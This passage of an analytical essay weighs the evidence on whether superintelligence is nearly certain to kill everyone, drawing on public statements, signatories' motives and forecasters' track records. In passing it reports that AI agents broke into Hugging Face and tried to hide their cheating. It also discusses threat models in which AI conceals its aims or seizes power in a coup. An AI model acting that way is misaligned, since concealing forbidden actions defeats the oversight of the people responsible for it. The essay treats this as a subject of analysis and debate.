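Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named a way of cheating in argument after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. A speaker makes a bold claim, defends a more modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the critic has left. The bold claim is like the bailey, the open land where people wanted to live and work, and the modest claim is like the motte, the strong tower they retreated to during an attack because the bailey was hard to defend.

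Shackel was writing about postmodernist philosophy. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped popularise the term, took an example from that field in his 2014 Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. The claim "reality is socially constructed" is hard to dispute if it means that people see the world through their culture's categories, so that one person calls a colour blue and another calls it green. But it is much harder to defend if it means that no culture's account of nature is truer than any other's.

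A critic of the early warnings could bring a similar charge. An advocate says superintelligence will kill everyone. When someone objects, the advocate asks whether there is at least some risk, and the objector agrees. The advocate then proposes measures that make sense only if doom is nearly certain. In the numbers above, the advocate has shown that W is 90% likely and mistakenly acts as if S were also 90% likely, when it is 9% likely.

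Shackel thought that diagnosing a doctrine in this way was "invariably fatal" to it. *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) points to obscurities in Shackel's account that complicate such strong statements. In probabilistic terms, the diagnosis is fatal only to an argument for S. It shows that the argument never supported S, so the probability of S stays at 9%.

The charge also requires that the same person defends both claims and confuses them. When Bengio defends a 20% risk and Yudkowsky defends near-certainty, neither has retreated from a bold claim to a weaker one. Yudkowsky and Soares put the bold claim in the title of their book, so they aren't hiding it. Even with a single speaker, the charge can be hard to prove, because someone who sincerely believes both claims and starts with the one more people will accept may sound just like someone who is cheating. Shackel himself wrote on the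 Oxford blog Practical Ethics that it is difficult to convict people of intellectual wrongs.

The advocate's best reply is that the modest claim may be enough to justify the policy. In the earlier example of a ten-year ban on superintelligence, the cheaper version was worthwhile if the risk of extinction was above 1.5%, and the costlier version if it was above 7.5%. An advocate who defends a 5% risk can therefore ask for the cheaper ban without relying on a stronger claim. But a 5% risk does not justify the costlier ban, and even more clearly does not justify airstrikes on data centres.

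A strong claim can matter to such decisions even if it is improbable. Suppose "near-certain" means 95%, and that somebody will build superintelligence with present methods unless there is a ban. A person who is 9% sure that doom is near-certain must then put the chance of extinction at 8.6% or more, before counting any milder danger, which is enough to justify either version of the ban. At 3% confidence the figure is 2.9%, which justifies only the cheaper one. Moving from 3% to 9% could therefore change how this person votes, even though they would still firmly disbelieve that doom is near-certain.

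## What does an endorsement of the weak claim reveal about the strong one?

The break-in at Hugging Face was evidence about how AI systems behave, whereas a signature under a declaration is evidence of what the signer believes, or at least is willing to say in public. The signature is evidence about AI only if the signer is sincere and knows the subject.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI hype, replied to Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario, but he thought Coxon could probably testify to what many people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, because Coxon had worked there for about three years.

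Governments and companies that endorse the weak claim usually don't say whether superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone, so their views on the strong claim are harder to interpret. They may doubt that claim or have left it out for some other reason.

### Doubt or drafting

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to say as much as is relevant and supported by their evidence. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy job and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance is regular. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

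The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration presumably did not believe that doom was nearly certain either. They wrote only of "catastrophic" harm, and if they had believed doom was nearly certain, nothing else in the declaration would have mattered as much.

However, the professor knows the student and can write whatever he likes, while 28 governments must agree on every sentence. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting some stronger sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all 28 accept it is 0.95^28, or about 24%, so the sentence would probably be cut even though almost every government would have accepted it. Governments influence one another, so the real chance could be higher, but a single firm objection is enough to block the sentence.

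Campaigners who collect individual signatures also simplify. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* asks people worried about extinction to sign a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence if the text "roughly expresses" their view, and explains that a statement for the general public can't contain every signer's nuances.

A missing signature is no easier to interpret, because someone can agree with a statement and still refuse to sign it. The economist Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that he would not sign a vague statement about AI and the economy because he feared that its organisers would later publish specific policies and that people would associate him with them.

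### A rise to 9% or a fall to 2.4%

How much this matters depends on how likely a body would be to stay silent about the strong claim if doom really were nearly certain. Take the person from the earlier example, who gives a 3% chance to near-certain doom, 27% to the moderate view and 70% to neither. Suppose a body then publishes a statement of the weak claim and nothing stronger.

Suppose such a statement has a probability of 0.8 if the moderate view is true and 0.038 if neither view is. Let x be its probability if doom is nearly certain. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of near-certain doom is

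0.03x / (0.03x + 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.038)

| Value of x | What it assumes about silence | Near-certain doom afterwards | Weak claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | It shows only how people drafted the text | 9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | It partly reflects doubt | 5.8% | 90% |
| 0.25 | It reflects enough doubt to cancel the gain | 3% | 89% |
| 0.2 | It mostly reflects doubt | 2.4% | 89% |

At 0.8, the statement supports near-certain doom only through the weak claim, so the probabilities of both rise by the same factor. At 0.2, the statement lowers the probability of near-certain doom, although the probability of the weak claim still rises from 30% to 89%. People can therefore disagree about how to interpret the silence and still agree about the weak claim.

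The break-even value is 0.25 because that is the statement's average probability if doom is not nearly certain. Between 0.25 and 0.8, near-certain doom becomes more probable, but the moderate view's probability grows by a larger factor. At 0.5, the probability of near-certain doom almost doubles, yet the moderate view goes from nine times as likely as near-certain doom to about fourteen times as likely.

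A body can also stay silent because it doesn't know. Suppose a body would always announce near-certain doom if it recognised it, and would otherwise act as if the moderate view were true. If it had only a 10% chance of recognising near-certain doom, x would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the probability of near-certain doom would rise to about 8%. Its silence would count against near-certain doom only if its chance of recognising the truth were above 69%. Few people would expect a ministry to have so high a chance when the technology does not yet exist.

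The signatories' silence about near-certain doom is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, even where it is a good guide to what they believe.

### Companies, officials and campaigners

AI companies may gain from describing their products as dangerous, because dangerous products also sound powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* contrasts the companies' warnings with the huge sums they are raising, and reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees recently sold shares worth $6.6 billion, or roughly $11 million each. The sale is weak evidence of what they believe, because someone who expects the world to end soon has a reason to cash out, but so does anyone with a fortune tied up in one company.

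Axios reported that critics also suspect the companies of wanting regulation that would favour large, established firms. But its journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post in which Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt.

If the critics are right, a company might publish the weak claim even if there were no serious danger, say with probability 0.4 instead of 0.038. Then, even if silence about near-certain doom is no evidence either way (x = 0.8), the company's statement raises the probability of the weak claim only from 30% to 46%, and that of near-certain doom from 3% to 4.6%.

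Investors may pay more for a company that is close to automating AI research, but probably not for one whose product will almost surely kill them. A company therefore has a commercial reason to talk about rapid self-improvement and moderate danger, and to keep quiet about near-certain doom, whether or not its executives expect it.

Securities law gives companies another motive to warn of risks. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if it hides one, so lawyers tend to include risks that they think unlikely. In the filing before its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic stated that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The statement warns investors, but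 it also makes the company's technology sound attractive. It is better evidence that Anthropic's research is speeding up, which the company can measure, than of how the speedup would end.

Officials who believe doom is nearly certain may not say so for fear of ridicule, so we can infer less from their silence. The same fear makes officials more credible when they endorse the weak claim, since they risk ridicule by doing so. Rishi Sunak told people not to lose sleep right after he quoted the statement on extinction, which looks like this kind of caution, though he may simply have meant it.

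Campaigners sometimes choose mild wording to encourage others to speak. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the one-sentence text was meant to help them do so. The center also wanted experts to know how many others shared their concern.

After Coxon's resignation, a group of social media users began attacking former employees and others who warn about AI, accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks. People who watched this happen have a reason to use milder words in public than in private.

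### Signing for other reasons

People may sign a text without believing what it says. In 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, about the letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Of these, 37 replied and 21 gave interviews (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory had not read the whole letter.

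These signers wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast. The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, but it shows that someone can sign a text while believing much less than it states. A reader who applied Grice's rule would overestimate how afraid these people were.

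The coalition that formed against Anthropic in November 2026 is an even clearer case. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November, a day before trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI despite warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises, and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

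Nate Soares signed it, although the text does not mention near-certain doom. His silence there obviously isn't doubt.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker signed the same statement. Two months earlier, in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander, he had stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the paperclip machine. The subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) nevertheless calls the dangers of AI real. Five days after the statement appeared, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) again criticised forecasts of extinction and Alexander's estimates, which put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

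Other signatories include Marcus; Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the doom-laden questions in the AI Impacts survey; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and the head of the Authors Guild, which has sued OpenAI over copyright. Dan Hendrycks, whose center organised the statement, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

They could all sign because the sentence about self-improving AI reports Anthropic's warning without endorsing it. Someone who believes the warning can call the company reckless, and someone who thinks it is exaggerated can call the company dishonest. The word "reckless" implies some danger, but that danger could be a company having too much power.

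Some signatories went much further in their own announcement. On the day the statement appeared, the Future of Life Institute warned that the pursuit of self-improving AI could kill millions of people. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke of a threat to billions. Aguirre and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, both signed the joint statement, which doesn't mention deaths. This is direct evidence that people who hold stronger views will sign a milder statement.

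Soares and Pinker hold opposite views on near-certain doom, so this coalition has no shared position on it. Larger bodies whose members have said less in public may also lack one.

### How a view becomes safe to voice

David Krueger is the AI researcher who suggested using a single sentence for the statement on extinction. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he recalled that he had known the arguments that AI would seek power and resist shutdown, but had assumed from researchers' silence that they must have good reasons not to worry.

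Krueger went to study under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, hoping to learn why AI researchers were not concerned about extinction. Instead, he told Canadian members of parliament, he found that nobody was really thinking about the question. For most of his time in the field, researchers treated extinction from AI as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it. He came to think that they were unconcerned mainly for cultural and historical reasons, such as the memory of earlier waves of excitement about AI that had ended in disappointment.

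Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, also describes how he changed his mind. Before he learned about deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, he did not expect human-level machines in his lifetime. He worried more about stupid algorithms deciding who got a job or a place at a good school.

By about 2016, other researchers had become polite about his work. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then describe their own research. For a while he thought the concern was becoming mainstream, but most of them had only stopped mocking it. An institution that lists loss of control among a dozen risks may likewise tolerate the idea more than believe it.

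Scott Alexander's 2019 blog post "Respectability Cascades" describes how such taboos can weaken. In his account, a few respectable people openly support something taboo, which makes it less taboo, so people who are even more respectable dare to join them. Alexander summarised the idea in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade* on Astral Codex Ten, using people who came out as gay as his example.

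That post is mainly about the opposite process, in which a harmless word becomes an insult because people who wish to avoid offence stop using it and only hostile people still do. Alexander wrote that he usually gives up such words when the change is about 70% complete. Something similar could happen to the claim of near-certain doom. If only campaigners state it, anyone else who does will sound like a campaigner, and cautious people will avoid it even if they find it convincing.

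Silence about the strong claim can reveal little about who believes it. Suppose ten colleagues privately agree that a danger is grave. One will say so regardless, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on, so all ten eventually speak. If the colleague who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, nobody joins the first speaker, and the other nine stay silent even though their beliefs haven't changed.

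Krueger's experience shows that experts' silence about extinction in 2012 was poor evidence against the weak claim. It is less helpful to defenders of near-certain doom today, because his colleagues had mostly not considered the question, whereas Pinker and Will MacAskill have read the case for doom and publicly rejected it. Critics of near-certain doom can cite that stated disagreement instead of inferring it from silence.

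### Better evidence than silence

Anonymous surveys would show whether people say less in public than they believe. Existing surveys suggest that AI researchers really do doubt the strong claim, since even those who did not have to defend their answers in public gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. But these researchers are not the same group as the signatories of a particular statement. A better test would ask those signatories, in confidence, how likely they think such an outcome is and whether they would have signed a stronger version.

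*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of AI companies, came close to being such a test. On the list that akrolsmir saved, 267 signatories withheld their names. Anonymity protected them from their employers, but they still had to endorse the same wording as everyone else. The 70 signatories who left a comment revealed more about their own views.

A signer's personal estimate is better evidence of whether they accept the strong claim than what a joint statement leaves out. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all signed the statement on extinction, and their estimates of various disasters run from 10% to 50%, which suggests that they reject near-certain doom. Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press is a reason for some caution, since people can also understate their estimates.

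Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations over safety, or mass statements, from leading AI companies since 2023, including the departure of OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever in May 2024. Concern is harder to fake when acting on it means giving up a valuable job, so someone who resigns over safety probably believes that something is badly wrong. But a 10% risk of extinction would be reason enough to leave, so a resignation does little to show whether someone holds a moderate estimate or is nearly certain.

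An executive's decision to keep building AI reveals more than an endorsement of the weak claim does. Executives who keep building with present methods probably don't believe that doom is nearly certain, because if it were, no amount of care would help. The exception is an executive who expects rivals to build superintelligence anyway and thinks that stopping alone would save nobody.

Rejected drafts would show most directly why the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention extinction. If negotiators proposed a sentence about it and one government struck it out, the omission reflects that government's objection and is very little evidence of what the other 27 thought. If nobody proposed one, the omission looks more like doubt or lack of interest.

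The Future of Life Institute quoted a line from the statement against Anthropic about the need to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but the published version does not contain it. The line may come from an earlier draft. If so, somebody removed a political demand before publication. The line does not mention extinction, so it gives no sign that the coalition ever considered saying more about doom.

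## Have the early warners earned trust on their remaining claims?

Institutions provide little evidence about whether doom is nearly certain, so a reader might turn to the people who first said it was. They warned about AI when most experts dismissed the subject, and AI turned out to matter enormously, so perhaps their remaining claims deserve belief too.

The journalist Dylan Matthews has moved some way towards this view. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and doubted those who worried about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he admits he was wrong. He had trusted mainstream institutions to notice a transformation coming, and had treated any argument with several imaginative leaps as frivolous. He now recommends engaging sceptically with wild predictions about AI, which falls well short of believing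 them.

### The record so far

Judging a track record requires dated predictions that events could have contradicted. A LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), collects such predictions from some 700 pages of debate between the two men from 2008 to 2013. For each topic, it compares how much the following years would have surprised each man's readers. Hanson did slightly better, although the result could range from a draw to a clear win for him, depending on how much weight each topic gets.

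The table lists the main items from that post, two older predictions from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), and predictions by Bostrom and Christiano. Several of Christiano's come from *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. The verdicts are for December 2026.

| Year | Prediction | Verdict | The other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky: nanotechnology arrives by 2010 and causes extinction by default | Failed | He was only about twenty |
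| 2001 | Yudkowsky: his own small team builds AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed | He later disowned his work from before 2003 |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky and Hanson: machine intelligence will be extremely important, probably this century | Borne out | The largest effects they expected have yet to come |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky: typing facts into a database will not produce AI (Hanson thought it promising) | Borne out | The best-known database, Cyc, still has customers |
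| 2008 | Yudkowsky: AI comes before computer copies of human brains (Hanson leaned the other way) | Borne out | Both were very unsure about dates |
| 2008 | Hanson: AI designs converge, so developers can easily share advances (Yudkowsky disagreed) | Borne out | An AI that rewrites its own code might still diverge |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky: algorithms matter far more than computing power | Failed | Better researchers might have needed less computing power |
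| 2008 | Hanson: AI needs a vast stock of human knowledge | Disputed | Chatbots learn from human text, but AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky: one AI leaves everything else behind in weeks or hours | Open | So far several companies have advanced together over years |
| 2014 | Bostrom: superintelligence probably follows human-level AI within years, not decades | Open | Chips, data or training time could slow it down |
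| 2014 | Bostrom: AI causes clumsy accidents first, then learns to hide its aims | First half borne out, second half open | A good safety record would fit both success and concealment |
| 2016–17 | Yudkowsky and Soares: it will be hard to specify what people value | Disputed | Chatbots judge ordinary cases well, but nobody has tested this on a superintelligence |
| 2021 | Christiano: world output doubles within four years before any AI catastrophe | Open | Yudkowsky expects no such boom |
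| 2021–22 | AI wins gold at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025: Yudkowsky at least 16%, Christiano 8% | It did, which favours Yudkowsky | Neither had studied the question closely |
| 2022 | Christiano: AI helps with alignment research before it doubles the pace of AI research | Borne out in a small way | Anthropic's best example is a single problem with a measurable score |
| 2022 | Christiano, agreeing with Yudkowsky: no consensus on the danger before AI is catastrophically risky, and perhaps a useless response | Disputed | Governments have acted, but not together |

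### Which methods would work

In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The present era of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, developers doubled the computing power of their training runs about every six months.

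Yudkowsky has since blamed this on the limited abilities of researchers, not on any basic fact about computer science. He may be right, because nobody knows how little computing power a human-level mind needs. But a government that relied on his view in 2008 would have wrongly focused on small teams of programmers instead of the people buying chips.

He also expected AI systems to have trouble learning from one another. He thought that if two of them each formed their own concept of an apple, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". But developers routinely adapt one network to new tasks, and can sometimes merge two related networks just by averaging the numbers inside them. Hanson had predicted something like this from economic history, where a new technology starts in many styles and then settles on one.

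Hanson's worst mistake was to praise Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it bogus.

Yudkowsky thinks he came off better than Hanson in their debate. He says that the language model GPT-3 proved him right, because one fairly simple network could handle many subjects, and that Hanson's view had ruled this out. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no passage from the debate in which Yudkowsky clearly predicted this result. The post's scoring is also open to dispute. One reader suspected that it credited Hanson with predictions he would not have recognised, and another likened forecasts to astrology when people still dispute their outcome.

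### How fast AI would improve

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed one clean test. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025 (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*), and Christiano accepted the result.

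Christiano had promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win. One bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%. Based on this result alone, someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of failure was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

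Before the result, Christiano also wrote that a win would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in capability, from 30% to about 50%. So he thought one success could support a stronger claim. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two bettors had looked for disagreements closer to their main dispute and found none that would be settled in time. One commenter thought most people working on deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. If so, the win shows little special insight.

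Some newer forecasters have strong records on the pace of AI progress. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay forecasting the years up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gives them an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 in a similar exercise, though his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about its effects on society.

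When such forecasters are wrong, they often guess too low. Matthews notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, while actual spending was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could handle looked too cautious by early March.

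The early warners have earned trust in their predictions of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. The claim that doom is nearly certain depends on whether anyone can control such systems, and their scores provide very little evidence about that.

### The broom and the cauldron

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Yudkowsky had earlier imagined someone wishing for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a literal-minded genie granting the wish by throwing her out.

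Current chatbots rarely misunderstand people like this. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) separates three tasks: an AI has to understand what people value, its developers have to specify those values in a form a machine can use as a goal, and the AI has to care about them. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, never denied that a superintelligence would understand what people value. Barnett argues that MIRI's members expected the other two tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made specifying values look much easier. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

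Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. If that had been true, AI would have learned to understand language too late for that ability to help with alignment.

Soares replies that most of the difficulty always lay in getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Other defenders of MIRI add that a rough copy of human judgment may work for everyday requests but fail when a superintelligence pushes it to extremes. Barnett accepts that GPT-4 does not show that an AI would care about human values.

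Barnett is probably right that MIRI's writers thought specifying values would be harder than it now looks. Since he wrote, the pessimists have gained some support for their claim that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so they seem to have known it was forbidden, and they did it anyway.

### Whether anyone would listen

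Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubted that there would be a "fire alarm", a moment when everyone agrees that AI is dangerous while there is still time. They also thought the world might respond badly even if everyone did agree. In 2019 Christiano gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge, but the Covid pandemic made him more pessimistic.

The Hugging Face break-in was nearly such an alarm, but experts disagreed about what it showed. Governments have since been more attentive than the pessimists feared, though they have not agreed on the binding international limits that Yudkowsky considers necessary.

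### Should people defer to Yudkowsky?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote his critique after Yudkowsky announced in 2022 that humanity could do little more than "die with dignity". The announcement frightened many readers although it contained few arguments, so they seemed to be relying on Yudkowsky's judgment. Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky has never asked them to do so.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had repeatedly made dramatic predictions with too much confidence. Yudkowsky forecast that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone, and he made a very similar forecast about AI. In the early 2010s, he also put the chance of doom from AI at around 50%, though his arguments still had large gaps. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has studied the risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate was in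 the low to middle single digits.

He admitted picking the examples because they were bad. In later reflections, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about deference and that he might drop one of the examples. He stood by the charge of overconfidence.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people with clean records have usually made no big claims, and that for original thinkers "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would correct Yudkowsky's estimates for overconfidence and then give the result a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some claims and everyone else is 10% sure. Ngo halves the 90% to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight:

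0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is twice the figure a person would reach by ignoring Yudkowsky. But even a generous admirer using this method would conclude that the claims Yudkowsky makes with confidence are unlikely to be true.

Ngo thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities rarely change a decision. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed. Preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50%. A charity choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

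Garfinkel also questioned whether the first person to take an idea seriously is the best judge of it. Pioneers have thought about it longest, but they may be attached to it, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

Being right early is also different from doing good. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj asks whether the early warnings did harm. The answer matters for judging the movement, but not its forecasts. Garfinkel imagines that Yudkowsky never published anything and a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into readers' heads. In that case Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but his predictions would be just as accurate.

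### A success and a failure

The effect of a mixed record can be calculated. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster is reliable about AI. The forecaster asserts S, the claim that doom is nearly certain. The reader thinks S is 60% likely if the forecaster is reliable and 5% likely if not. Overall, S is then 16% likely:

20% × 60% + 80% × 5% = 16%

Now one of the forecaster's other predictions comes true. Reliable forecasters would have got it right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that this forecaster is reliable becomes

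0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

Then another prediction fails, which happens to reliable forecasters 30% of the time and to unreliable ones 70% of the time.

| What the reader has learned | Chance that the forecaster is reliable | Probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 16% |
| One success | 31% | 22% |
| One success and one failure | 16% | 14% |

The failure more than cancels the success, because unreliable forecasters fail this test 2.3 times as often as reliable ones, while reliable forecasters pass the first test only 1.8 times as often as unreliable ones.

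The result depends heavily on the 50%. Someone who predicts that every new technology will transform or destroy the world will be right about AI without any special insight. If such people make up most of the unreliable group, perhaps 80% of that group would have got this prediction right, and the success raises S only from 16% to 17%. Garfinkel's nanotechnology example therefore matters, even though Yudkowsky was so young.

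Counting one success twice causes the opposite error. The predictions that AI would be important and that governments would eventually notice it are largely the same success. A reader who treats them as two independent successes would raise S to 30% instead of 22%.

### Right for which reason, and who else?

Even a successful forecast may support the forecaster's conclusion more than the model behind it. Yudkowsky expected AI to become powerful through a few deep insights rather than huge amounts of data and computing power. He deserves credit for choosing the right subject, but his prediction of near-certain doom depends on the details of his model, such as how suddenly AI becomes dangerous and how little people can learn beforehand.

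In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky confuses this with the claim that they cannot learn anything useful from experiments before then, which Christiano rejects. He also expects AI's ability to improve itself to grow gradually, so that AI speeds up alignment research along with everything else.

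Others besides Yudkowsky also made the weak claim. Turing and Good warned of the danger decades earlier, and Hanson agreed in 2011 that somebody should work on it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting at which Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei questioned Yudkowsky about his institute's plans. They doubted his strategy but took the subject seriously enough to argue about it.

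If being early earns trust, all these people have earned some, but they disagree about doom. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* at first put Yudkowsky's probability of doom above 99% and Hanson's below 1%, but later qualified this because Hanson might be content with a future that Yudkowsky would call doom. If a reader trusts two early warners equally, and one says 99% and the other 1%, their average is 50%. When the weak claim they share comes true, both deserve more trust, but the average is still 50%.

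Only predictions on which the early warners disagree can show which of them to believe about their remaining claims. Christiano offered to compare forecasts with Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky chose. Their main disagreement is about what happens before a catastrophe. Christiano expects a four-year period in which the world economy doubles, growing about 19% a year, while Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary growth until everyone suddenly dies. This is hard to bet on because Christiano could collect during the boom, but Yudkowsky could not collect if he were right, since everyone would be dead.
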